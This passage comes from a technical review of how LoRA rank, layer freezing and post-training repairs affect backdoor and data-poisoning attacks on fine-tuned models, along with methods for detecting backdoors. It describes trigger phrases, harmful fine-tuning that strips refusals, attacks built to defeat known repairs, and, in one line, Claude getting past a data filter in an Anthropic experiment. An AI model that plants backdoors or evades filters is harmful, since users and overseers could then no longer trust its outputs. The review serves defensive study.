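Their step from the kernel to information theory is weaker. They use two summaries of the kernel's eigenvalues (its strengths along its main directions) and claim that both are always lower for LoRA. The first, "information bits", is half the logarithm of a determinant. That equals half the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, but they sum the eigenvalues themselves. The correct sum could be higher for LoRA, because LoRA removes some small eigenvalues whose logarithms are negative. The second, Rényi entropy, has a factor 1/(1 − *q*), where *q* is an order that the analyst picks. When *q* is above 1, this factor is negative and the inequality reverses. The simpler result, that LoRA's kernel is no larger than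 that of full fine-tuning, doesn't depend on either step.

### The BERT experiments

Liang and colleagues tested their predictions on BERT-large, an older language model, using six tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-8 LoRA, training for up to 10,000 steps and repeating each run five times.

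The backdoor attack added a trigger, a short string of punctuation, to some training texts and changed their labels to 1. Robustness was measured as the model's accuracy on test texts with the same trigger added. LoRA did up to 30 points better than full fine-tuning on tasks such as film reviews and duplicate questions, and about the same on grammar. Both methods kept their normal performance on texts without the trigger.

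When the labels of randomly chosen training examples were flipped, a form of untargeted poisoning, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. The gap was small on film reviews, larger on detecting duplicate questions and matching questions to answers, and it widened as more labels were flipped.

Varying the rank from 4 to 512 made little difference with clean data. With flipped labels, accuracy dropped markedly once the rank fell below a threshold, about 16 for film reviews. Resistance to the backdoor fell as the rank rose. Lowering the rank to resist backdoors may therefore reduce resistance to bad labels, at least on some tasks.

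Results on four more backdoor attacks give a better idea of how much LoRA helps. The accuracy and recall that Liang and colleagues report on the triggered texts imply that about 51% of the test texts already had the attacker's label. These figures also give the rate at which the other texts were wrongly assigned that label, which is about 8% for an adapter trained on clean data.

| Trigger | Attacker's label after full fine-tuning | Attacker's label after LoRA |
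|---|---|---|
| Several triggers combined | 33% | 19% |
| Clean-label poison | 12% | 11% |
| The instruction given to the model | 99% | 95% |
| A style of writing | 49% | 27% |

LoRA roughly halved the success of two attacks. It made almost no difference to the clean-label attack, which barely worked on either model, or to the instruction attack, which nearly always worked on both.

LoRA's advantage shrank further on a newer generative model. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on instructions of which 2% were poisoned, using three kinds of backdoor meant to make the model answer requests it should refuse. The attacks succeeded 87% to 93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% after LoRA. Every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/99, which suggests 99 test prompts. If so, the largest gap is six prompts, or about 1.3 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

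### Initialisation

The theory also predicts that a smaller starting variance for A should strengthen resistance to backdoors and weaken resistance to bad labels. Liang and colleagues tested variances from 0.001/n to 2/n, where the usual value is 1/(3n). Smaller variances improved results under backdoor attack, but changing the variance had almost no effect with flipped labels. They suggest that the weights change during training, so the starting values don't fix the kernel as the theory assumes.

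The backdoor result also depended on the scheme for drawing random numbers. With one scheme and 0.15% of the data poisoned, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.5% as the factor rose from 0.33 to 2, but the standard deviation across runs was 6.4 points at a factor of 2. With a Gaussian scheme, accuracy stayed between 92.6% and 93.1%, about the same as without poisoning, so the attack failed at every variance.

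They advise using the lowest rank that still performs the task well, and a small starting variance. The advice on rank has more support than the advice on variance. In the theory, cutting the variance to a tenth shrinks this layer's kernel to a tenth, and a learning rate ten times lower would slow learning through the layer by the same amount. Part of the benefit of a small variance may therefore come from slower training, which a user can get without changing the initialisation.

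### Other evidence on rank

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *SCOUT*, a paper on filtering poisoned text. They fine-tuned small language models on text classification tasks, once with rank-16 LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was 6.3 points more accurate on average, and accuracy at diagnosing illnesses from symptoms, for example, rose from 82.34% to 86.25%. Backdoors also succeeded more often with full fine-tuning. The paper gives no attack success rates for the fully fine-tuned models, so it supports the direction of Liang and colleagues' result but not its size.

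*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* provides a cleaner test of rank because it used the same learning rate, number of steps and α at every rank. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 546 clean examples and 25 poisoned ones to flag prompts that try to hijack a chatbot. The trigger, a reference to a technical standard, made the model call such prompts harmless.

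| Rank | Attack success with 25 poisoned examples | Accuracy on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% |

In the three rank-8 runs, which used different random seeds, the attack succeeded between 51.7% and 55.0% of the time, so the difference from rank 16 is unlikely to be chance. Lowering the rank did not reduce accuracy, but it didn't give much protection either. At rank 16, the attack succeeded 46% of the time with 18 poisoned examples and 56% with 19, so halving the rank did about as much as removing six of the 25 poisoned examples. An attacker who could add a few more might restore the original success rate, though the experiment tested rank 8 only with 25.

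In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) studied models that complete computer code. Their attacker trains a model to write insecure code whenever the developer's existing code follows a particular formatting style, then publishes the model. With a 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of security flaw, the attack's success rate on real code rose from 53.5% at rank 4 to 64.3% at rank 32. They report similar results for other flaws. The test set had 441 scripts, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points. The rise is therefore probably real, but modest for an eightfold increase in rank.

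These studies probably agree because a backdoor requires the model to make a fine distinction. A triggered input closely resembles a clean input that must produce a different output, and a model with more trainable directions can separate the two more easily. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which studies text-to-image models, compares LoRA's low-rank update to a low-pass filter because the update favours broad, smooth changes. It has trouble learning that "a cool car" should produce a cat while "a car" still produces a car.

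### Why a resistant adapter can still carry a backdoor

*When LoRA Betrays* describes this difficulty as an obstacle to overcome, since the paper is about how to build backdoored adapters that pass for harmless ones. An attacker who runs the training can adjust the method until the backdoor works.

Tran and colleagues backdoored Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, using an adapter of only rank 4 because of memory limits. After training on thousands of poisoned examples for each security flaw, the model wrote insecure code for 72% to 95% of the triggered prompts, depending on the flaw. Users of such a model can't choose the rank, because the attacker chose it before publishing.

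LoRA also fails against attackers who can only supply training data, if they supply enough of it. Afane and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% of their training sets and tested four standard attacks on two models and three datasets. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time in 18 of the 24 combinations, and the lowest success rate was 55%. Attackers could therefore usually control models described as more resistant than full fine-tuning.

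This resistance does not apply to a backdoor already in the base model, which Luong and Chen found ordinary LoRA tends to preserve. A low rank is also no reason to trust a stranger's adapter, although *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that signs of a backdoor may show up in the weights at ranks from 8 to 32.

### Conflicting evidence on wrong labels

*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) cites earlier work in which the limited capacity of LoRA-like methods made them more robust to wrong labels than full fine-tuning, but worse at learning from clean examples.

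*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A rank-*r* update to a *d* × *k* matrix has r(d + k − r) free parameters, so it can't fit every possible set of labels once there are more training examples than free parameters. The model then has to learn the general pattern instead of memorising the wrong labels.

This limit would hardly affect the bicycle firm. For one 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 update has 8 × 2,040 = 16,320 free parameters, and even a rank-1 update has 2,047, more than the firm's two thousand photographs. LoRA usually adapts many matrices at once, which raises the total. As Steele points out, the limit also shows only that the adapter cannot fit *some* sets of labels, not that it cannot fit a given set of mistakes.

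Steele also derives the rank that gives the lowest error:

r* ∝ (n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2κ+1))

where *n* is now the number of training examples, η the share of wrong labels, and κ measures how quickly a low-rank update can capture the task. The best rank falls as η rises, but only slowly. With κ = 1, going from no wrong labels to 30% lowers it by about 8%, from 16 to 15, for example. The derivation is exact only for squared error, so for a classifier it is a guide to the trend.

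Steele finds labelling mistakes by training a low-rank and a high-rank adapter on the same data and flagging the examples that only the high-rank one has learned. On a set of news articles, it found wrong labels with an F1 score of 91.1%. The firm could use this to choose photographs for an employee to recheck, but the method targets labelling errors and can't be assumed to find clean-label poison.

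### Learning rate and training steps

Differences in training may explain part of the conflict. Liang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low-rank LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. They reasonably tuned the rates to get stable, competitive results from each method, but as a result, their comparisons between these two groups vary the learning rate along with the rank or method. If the rate changed near rank 16, that change could have helped create the threshold on film reviews.

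In Steele's analysis, training learns the general pattern first and the wrong labels later. The changeover comes after a number of steps proportional to

log(1/η) / (γσ)

where γ is the learning rate and σ is the strength of the weakest part of the genuine pattern. A learning rate ten times higher brings the changeover ten times sooner, and a larger share of wrong labels also brings it forward. Liang and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps with eight examples in each, which on a dataset the size of the firm's would be 40 passes. Their low-rank adapters may have trained long enough, and fast enough, to start learning the flipped labels. The two papers would then disagree less about LoRA than about when to stop. This is only a possible explanation, because Steele's analysis also relies on a simplified, linear picture of training.

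The learning rate probably doesn't explain LoRA's advantage against backdoors in the BERT tests. Souly and colleagues found that higher rates let a backdoor take hold with fewer poisoned examples, so a higher rate for LoRA should have helped the attacker. But equal rates wouldn't make the comparison fair either, because LoRA's smaller kernel makes it learn less from each step at the same rate. Where full fine-tuning is also more accurate, as in the tests by Afane and colleagues, LoRA may have learned less of everything, including the trigger. Learning less can't explain the rank-8 result on prompt hijacking, where the adapter learned the task as well as larger adapters did.

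Limiting how closely a model fits its training data may be a defence in its own right. *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, a 2022 paper, proposes simple changes to training for this purpose. A firm could use fewer steps and a lower learning rate with any fine-tuning method, but the resulting classifier might be less accurate.

### Choosing by threat

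The firm can test the ranks on photographs it took itself. It could train adapters at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 with the same learning rate and number of steps, and drop any rank that loses accuracy. Then it could flip 5% of the labels and retrain, to see whether the lower ranks do worse. Finally, it could paste a sticker of its own on 25 damaged bicycles, label them "sound", retrain and compare how well the trigger works at each rank. This last test can rule out an unsafe rank but can't prove that a rank is safe, because a real attacker may use a subtler trigger.

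| Main threat | Choice of adapter | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor in the training data, such as the dealer's stickers | LoRA at the lowest rank that keeps accuracy; a low learning rate and few passes | Several language-model studies agree on the direction, but enough poison defeats it |
| Many wrong labels | Start at rank 16, compare with higher ranks and full fine-tuning, and stop early | Conflicting, and sensitive to training settings |
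| One chosen input, such as the cracked frame | No rank to recommend; keep the exact base model private and use augmentation | None of these studies tested LoRA against it |
| A backdoor in the base model | Don't rely on standard LoRA at any rank; choose another base model | Strong for simple backdoors in language models |
| A backdoor in somebody else's adapter | A low rank gives no protection; train your own or check the source | Strong, since attackers have succeeded even at rank 4 |

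## Freezing chosen layers of a language model

LoRA's rank limits how far every adapted layer can change. A user can instead freeze a few layers that matter for one behaviour and train the rest freely. Most proposals of this kind aim to protect a language model's refusal of harmful requests. Researchers call a model aligned when its developer has trained it to refuse such requests.

Suppose the bicycle firm also wants a customer chatbot, and fine-tunes an aligned language model on its old customer conversations. In a few of these, an employee explained how to cut through a bicycle lock. An attacker who can get conversations into the training set might add a hundred much more harmful ones. The firm, or the hosted service that trains the model for it, wants the chatbot to learn about bicycles and keep refusing harmful requests.

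### Finding the layers

One way to choose which layers to freeze is to see where fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representations most, and freeze those layers the next time. Another is to look for the layers that let the model tell a harmful request from a harmless one. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests the second approach in more detail.

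A language model chooses its next token using the vector at the last position of the prompt. In the template that Li and colleagues used, every prompt ends with the same colon, so this vector starts out the same for every question. Each layer then changes it using the rest of the prompt. Li and colleagues recorded the vector after every layer for 100 harmless and 100 malicious questions, and measured the angles between randomly chosen pairs. In the first layers, the angle between a harmless and a malicious question was no larger than the angle between two harmless ones. Somewhere in the middle of the network it became larger, and the difference grew quickly before levelling off.

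This gives only a rough band of layers. To find its edges, the experimenters multiplied the weights in a band by a number close to 1 and counted refusals. Aligned models already refuse nearly all malicious questions, so the count for those barely changes. The experimenters instead used 721 harmless questions containing alarming verbs, like asking how to kill a computer process, which these models sometimes refuse by mistake.

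Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, refused 169 of these questions. With the weights of layers 9 to 12 multiplied by 1.15, it refused 187. Extending the band up to layer 13 gave 227 refusals, up to layer 14 gave 237, and up to layer 15 gave only 218, so the upper edge is layer 14. Extending the band down to layer 6 raised the count to 297, but adding layer 5 cut it to 189. The "safety layers" of this model are therefore 6 to 14. The same procedure gave layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 11 in Google's Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

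Li and colleagues found no gap in three of these models before alignment training, and concluded that alignment creates the safety layers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained a linear classifier on the internal vectors of other models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The classifier scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 91% to 94% of the time in models without alignment training, and 95% to 98% of the time in their aligned versions. Pretraining apparently supplies most of the distinction, and alignment may mainly connect it to refusing.

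### What freezing them achieved at first

Li and colleagues call their method SPPFT, for safely partial-parameter fine-tuning. It freezes the safety layers and trains the rest of the model. They tested it with three harmless datasets, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of 520 malicious questions that a model answered, averaged over the four models.

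| Fine-tuning data | Every layer trained | SPPFT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions and answers | 25.5 | 3.5 |
| Answers that all begin with an eager phrase like "Sure" | 58.0 | 2.8 |
| Half ordinary; half with a trigger phrase and an eager answer | about 58 | about 4 |

The choice of layers mattered. With the second dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 59% of the malicious questions when no layers were frozen and 7% when layers 6 to 14 were frozen. Freezing layers 15 to 31 gave 51%, although that is nearly twice as many layers. Freezing layers 0 to 5 gave 71%, which is worse than freezing none. Scores on the fine-tuning task were about the same with SPPFT as with full fine-tuning.

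The third dataset is called a backdoor attack, but the test still measures the loss of refusals. The result therefore doesn't show whether freezing layers would prevent a backdoor like the one from Souly and colleagues, which left ordinary refusals intact.

SPPFT worked less well when the data were openly harmful. Li and colleagues mixed harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones and measured what share of malicious questions the models then answered.

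| Harmful examples added | Llama-2-7B-Chat, every layer trained | Llama-2-7B-Chat, SPPFT | Phi-3-mini, every layer trained | Phi-3-mini, SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

Freezing delayed the loss of refusals, and an attacker who could quadruple the poison still got most of what he wanted.

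### A hundred harmful examples

Lee and colleagues asked whether a correctly located band of layers can also be defended. They used six aligned models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (derived from Llama), OLMo-2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They attacked the models with ordinary rank-16 LoRA training on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, using three random seeds.

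They located the layers differently from Li and colleagues. They ran the original and the attacked model on the same text and, at one chosen layer, replaced the attacked model's vectors with the original's, for the prompt and for every generated token. If refusals return, the layers above the chosen one can still produce them when given the original model's vectors. On Llama, replacing the vectors at layer 12 restored almost no refusals, while replacing them at layer 15 restored refusal of 77% to 91% of harmful requests. In earlier runs, the change had appeared nearer layer 17, so they froze layers 0 to 17, which is 18 of the 32, and repeated the attack on the rest.

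Before the attack, Llama refused 92% to 96% of a set of standard harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it refused 0% to 1%, whether or not 18 of its layers were frozen. The other five models, each frozen up to its own measured depth, refused at most 3% after the attack. Full fine-tuning with the same 18 Llama layers frozen gave the same result as LoRA, so the adapter doesn't explain why freezing failed to preserve refusals.

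Freezing did help when there were fewer examples. As a control, Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network, to check that any benefit came from the layers' position and not just from training fewer parameters. The figures are percentages of harmful requests refused, across seeds.

| Model | Harmful examples | Before the attack | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen at the other end |
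|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 92–96 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 99–100 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 99–100 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 97–99 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 93–94 | 5–13 | 85–93 | 80–87 |

On Llama, freezing the layers still protected the model with 10 fine-tuning examples but had failed by 25. The Yi result provides little evidence on whether the position of the frozen layers matters, because the control protected the model almost as well. The larger OLMo model is missing because fine-tuning on 5 or 10 examples didn't remove its refusals even with nothing frozen.

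### Why the damage moves

Each layer of these models adds something to the vector it receives and passes the sum on:

h_{i+1} = h_i + u_i(h_i)

where u_i is the contribution of layer *i*. The frozen early layers can go on marking a request as harmful, but a refusal also needs the later layers to read that mark and turn it into words like "I cannot". Training on harmful examples lowers the loss by making compliant answers more likely, and it can do this through any layer it is allowed to change. If the early layers are out of reach, the later ones can learn to ignore the mark or to add something that outweighs it.

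The measurements fit this account. The linear classifier, trained on the original model, could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones in the attacked models, so the attack had left much of their ability to recognize harmful prompts intact. When Lee and colleagues repeated the vector replacement on frozen versions of Llama, it restored refusals at a higher layer once the freeze covered the original one.

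| Layers frozen | Shallowest layer at which replacement restored refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15 to 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

A restricted attack also changes each trainable matrix more. With only four of the 32 layers left to train, the average change per matrix was 1.57 times that of the unrestricted attack, while the total change was 0.55 times as large. These figures are consistent because the total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and √(4/32) × 1.57 is about 0.56.

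An attack can succeed by training very few layers. When it could train only the last layer, four of the six models refused at most 11% of harmful requests. The other two, both OLMo models, resisted much better, with the smaller refusing 66% to 73% and the larger 90% to 96%. Training only the first four layers brought refusal to 32% or less on all six. This is a particular problem for SPPFT, because its frozen bands all start at layer 6 or later and leave the first four layers trainable.

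### Why a second judge saw some benefit

These refusal rates come from a program that looks for phrases like "I cannot" or "I apologize" near the start of an answer. Lee and colleagues also used Llama-Guard, a Meta model, to classify the same answers as safe or unsafe. By that measure, the freeze helped on every model. It reduced the share of unsafe answers after training on 100 harmful examples from 89–95% to 23–63% on the larger OLMo model, but only from 94–98% to 89–92% on Llama. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave almost no such benefit.

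The two judges give different results because some answers neither refuse nor help. Among 1,800 answers from the frozen models, 30% contained no refusal phrase but counted as safe, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. Two-thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning. Asked for a program to steal a company's data, one model repeated the request and added that this was highly illegal and unethical. The frozen layers probably still detected the harm, while the retrained layers no longer produced refusals. For the firm, such an answer is odd but does little damage, so the phrase count alone overstates how badly freezing fails. On Llama, though, about nine in ten answers were still unsafe.

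### How the earlier tests differed

Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT as published, with full fine-tuning, on the same four models and with the same layer bands. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, down from more than 92%. The published band did not clearly beat an equally wide band elsewhere in any of the four models.

They attribute the difference from the earlier results to the data, because the published evaluation used ordinary instructions and backdoor examples. That leaves out the tests in which Li and colleagues mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones, where SPPFT kept some of its effect at 100 harmful examples. Part of the remaining difference may come from the 1,000 ordinary examples in those tests, which also used half the learning rate of the later ones. The scoring method is a less likely explanation, at least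 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, since Llama-Guard classified 81% to 90% of the frozen model's answers as unsafe in the later tests.

Li and colleagues assume that a hosted service filters out openly harmful examples before training, so freezing layers only has to protect against examples that look harmless. If so, their first three datasets are the right test. But a determined attacker can get past a filter, as Claude did in Anthropic's experiment. Safety layers might be more useful for filtering the data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the representations in such layers to find training examples that would weaken refusals, and removes them before training.

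### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues draw five checks from their failures, which apply to repairs made after training as well as to freezing:

1. **Tell the attacker about the defence.** They tried repairing attacked models by removing the two strongest directions from each matrix's weight change. This brought refusal back to 76–100% on four models. An attacker who knew of the repair and trained with a penalty that spread the change evenly over many directions brought it down to zero on Llama.
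2. **Report the range in which it works.** The Llama freeze holds at five harmful examples and fails at a hundred, so either figure alone would mislead.
3. **Test harmless requests too.** One repair made Qwen refuse 98% of harmful requests, but the repaired model also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
4. **Compare with a control of the same size.** Another repair kept only the part of the weight change that lay along directions linked to alignment. Against two attacks designed to evade the first repair, simply shrinking the weight change by the same amount worked just as well.
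5. **Give the defender something to measure.** A detector calibrated on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama flagged only 3 of 14 attacks that the first repair had failed to undo.

The checks take few resources to run, and the fourth would be the easiest to add to published defences. The evidence for them is narrower than the list suggests, because every attack used the same collection of harmful examples, and only Llama was used to test repairs against attackers who know about the repairs.

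### Repairing two layers instead of freezing a band

In *SLDR* (selective layers recovery and dynamic routing), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also start from the idea that a few layers matter most, but they repair the model after the user's training, which can change any layer. The method is meant for a company that runs a fine-tuning service.

The method first scores each layer of the aligned model. It counts how many harmless but alarming questions the model refuses with the layer's weights multiplied by 1 + α, subtracts the count with the weights multiplied by 1 − α, and divides the difference by α. It does this for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, and the larger result is the layer's score. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 scored +200, so scaling up its weights makes refusals more common, while layer 12 scored −185, so scaling up its weights makes them rarer. A single block of adjacent layers, as chosen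 in SPPFT, can therefore contain layers with opposite effects on refusals.

After the customer's fine-tuning, SLDR trains a small LoRA adapter on only the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers. When a request arrives, the service compares the model's internal vector for it with stored examples of harmful and harmless requests. If the vector is more similar to the harmful examples, the service switches the adapter on. Otherwise, the customer's fine-tuned model answers without the adapter.

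Zhang and colleagues tested this mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to judge film reviews, with harmful examples mixed into the training data. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that Llama-Guard classifies as unsafe. Averaged over poisoning rates from 0% to 20%, the score was 11.54 without a defence and 0.08 with SLDR, while accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 92%. With SLDR, the harmful score stayed at or below 0.40 even when every training example was harmful.

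They also varied the size of the training set while keeping a tenth of it harmful.

| Training examples | Harmful ones among them | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, SLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 3.50 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11.40 | 0.00 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 26.20 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 30.70 | 0.40 |

The share of poison stayed the same, but the score without the defense rose almost ninefold. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' results on poison counts and percentages, but it isn't a clean test, because the model also trained for four times as many steps on the largest set as on the smallest.

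SLDR did much better than two rival defences when the customer's training updated every parameter, with a harmful score of 1.10 compared with 47.70 and 51.10. Most of the repair seems to come from retraining on safe answers, and the choice of layers seems to add a little. On Mistral, the score fell from 49.40 without a defence to 0.20 with the repair adapter trained on other layers, and to 0.10 with it trained on the two chosen layers. On Qwen, it fell from 3.20 to 0.90 and 0.20 respectively.

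The switch is the weaker part. When Zhang and colleagues translated harmful requests into Zulu, SLDR scored 61.53, only a little below the 66.82 of both the undefended model and the original aligned model. Fine-tuning therefore hadn't caused this weakness, but an attacker could still use it. The harmful examples in the main tests also came from a public collection, and an attacker who knew about the repair could write poison aimed at it. By the first of the five checks, the near-zero scores apply only to an attacker who doesn't know the defence.

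### Who a freeze protects

Freezing works in one case, the firm's lock-cutting conversations. Lee and colleagues trained Llama with and without layers 0 to 17 frozen, using sets of 100 examples, some harmful and the rest ordinary instructions.

| Harmful share of the 100 examples | Harmful requests refused, nothing frozen | Harmful requests refused, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
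| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The model with frozen layers still learned the ordinary task. Its average loss on unseen answers (lower is better) fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with between 1.44 and 1.53 without the freeze. That is a small sacrifice for keeping most refusals when a few bad examples get into the training data.

The firm can't assume that the 5% figure holds for a larger dataset. In 2,000 conversations, 5% would be 100 harmful examples, and the freeze failed on every model trained on 100 harmful examples alone. It is unknown how many the firm could tolerate among 1,900 harmless ones, though the tests by Li and colleagues suggest that the freeze can withstand somewhat more when the data includes ordinary examples and the learning rate is low. The firm could find out by adding 5, 10, 25 and 100 harmful examples to copies of its own data, training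 on each copy with the freeze and counting refusals.

A hosted service can also freeze layers when its customers fine-tune a model, but anyone who downloads the weights can train any layer. Open models therefore need a defence built into the weights before release. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this by repeatedly simulating a long attack and training the model to stay safe after it. In tests on a small Qwen model, harmful fine-tuning of every parameter succeeded on 18% of requests in one benchmark, compared with 56% without the defence. With a different set of harmful training data, it succeeded on 71% instead of 76%, so the protection depends heavily on what the attacker trains on.

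Freezing is therefore a sensible precaution for a firm that trusts its base model, runs its own training and expects a few harmful examples to get in by accident. If an attacker controls how many harmful examples go in, freezing only raises the number they need, which on Llama was somewhere between 10 and 25.

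## Testing and repairing the fine-tuned model

Once the bicycle firm has trained its sorter, it should first check the model's accuracy on photographs that weren't used in training. This catches a botched training run and most untargeted poisoning. It gives almost no information about the attacks by the cracked-frame seller and the sticker dealer, because the test set contains neither the seller's photograph nor the dealer's sticker.

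*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a May 2026 study, shows how little poisoning can change a model's test accuracy. The study used adapters trained to detect prompts meant to hijack a chatbot. An adapter trained on clean data classified 95.7% of 116 test prompts correctly. One trained with 50 poisoned examples scored 94.8%, a difference of one prompt, yet the trigger fooled it every time.

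### What each kind of test needs

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compare the main families of tests by what the user must have.

| Test | What the user needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a trigger | The model, some clean inputs and a list of answers the attacker might want | Hard when the answer is free text |
| Looking for outliers among training examples | The training data, poison included | Can't find an inherited backdoor |
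| Probing with many candidate inputs | A model that runs, and a guess at the kind of trigger | Misses triggers unlike those tried |
| Inspecting the weights | The weights, and usually other models for comparison | A cut-off for one model may fail on another |
| Watching inputs in use | Each input as it arrives | Acts only when the attacker does |

A firm that trained through a hosted service usually can't see the weights, so it can test the model only by running it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes testing such a model by feeding its outputs back in as inputs.

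Many of these ideas come from work on image classifiers in 2018 and 2019. For each category, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put every image in that category. A backdoor is a shortcut to one category, so that category should need an unusually small patch. Neural Cleanse divides each patch size's distance from the median by the typical distance from the median, and flags a category that scores above 2.

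This rule can't work for the bicycle sorter, which has only two categories. Both patch sizes are equally far from their median, so both score about 0.67, however different the patches are. The firm could instead compare its patch sizes with those of a sorter trained only on its own photographs.

Spectral signatures, a 2018 outlier filter, needs the poisoned examples, so it can't help a user whose base model was already poisoned. STRIP, from 2019, checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each input with several random others and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, since a trigger should override the rest of the image.

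These methods are harder to apply to language models. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) points out that trigger search mostly assumes a fixed target, such as one category or one word. A backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request doesn't have a fixed target.

The adapter study tried simplified versions of both older tests on three clean and three poisoned adapters. A random search for triggers separated the two groups perfectly. STRIP ranked them in exactly the wrong order, because the clean adapters gave steady answers when the tester added unrelated text and the poisoned adapters' answers varied. Anyone using STRIP on a new kind of model should first check whether steady answers indicate a poisoned model or a clean one.

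### How the poisoned adapters behaved

The adapter study added poison to 546 clean examples and measured how often the trigger worked. Percentages in the second column are relative to the clean examples.

| Poisoned examples | Share | Success, Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters | Success, Qwen with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 96% |
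| 19 | 3.5% | 56% | not tested |
| 23 | 4.2% | 92% | not tested |

Most of these figures average three training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of examples to poison. The runs varied widely near the threshold. With five poisoned examples, the larger model's three runs gave 3%, 15% and 58%. The smaller model's standard deviation was 22 percentage points with 22 poisoned examples and 2 points with 23. A firm that plants its own sticker to test whether its training resists backdoors should therefore repeat the training several times.

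The trained trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard, but phrases not used in training also activated the backdoor. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations activated it in the smaller Qwen model 96% of the time, similar citations of other authorities 17% of the time, and random rare phrases 3% of the time.

Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, learned something different from the same kind of data. In the two runs where the attack mostly worked, the model responded to the opening "per", so a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" activated the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time. When the trigger was a longer phrase made of ordinary words, only close copies of it also worked. A tester can therefore find a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger, but nobody can yet predict which part of a trigger a model will respond to.

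### Probing compared with scanning the weights

The study's behavioural test adds each of 21 phrases to malicious prompts and records how often the adapter classifies the prompts as harmless. The score is the highest rate for any phrase minus the average across all 21. A clean adapter scores close to zero, while a backdoored one usually has at least one phrase with a rate well above the average.

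This test perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones when the list contained an RFC citation, even if it left out the real trigger. Without any RFC citations, it caught 25 of the 30. It failed on the longer trigger when the list contained nothing similar. The three poisoned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029.

Without running the model, the weight scan computes the size of the LoRA update BA in each of 196 adapted matrices, adjusts for the matrix dimensions, and measures how much the sizes vary. It also correctly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones in all 34 cases, in under a second each, although the lowest poisoned value was only 1% above the highest clean one.

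The scan then failed on the larger Qwen model because changing the seed moved the measure more than the poison did. A random poisoned adapter scored above a random clean one with probability 0.65, against 0.5 for guessing. A cut-off set at rank 16 also flagged nothing at rank 8 and everything at rank 32. The behavioural cut-off of 0.025 did carry over to the larger Qwen model and to Llama.

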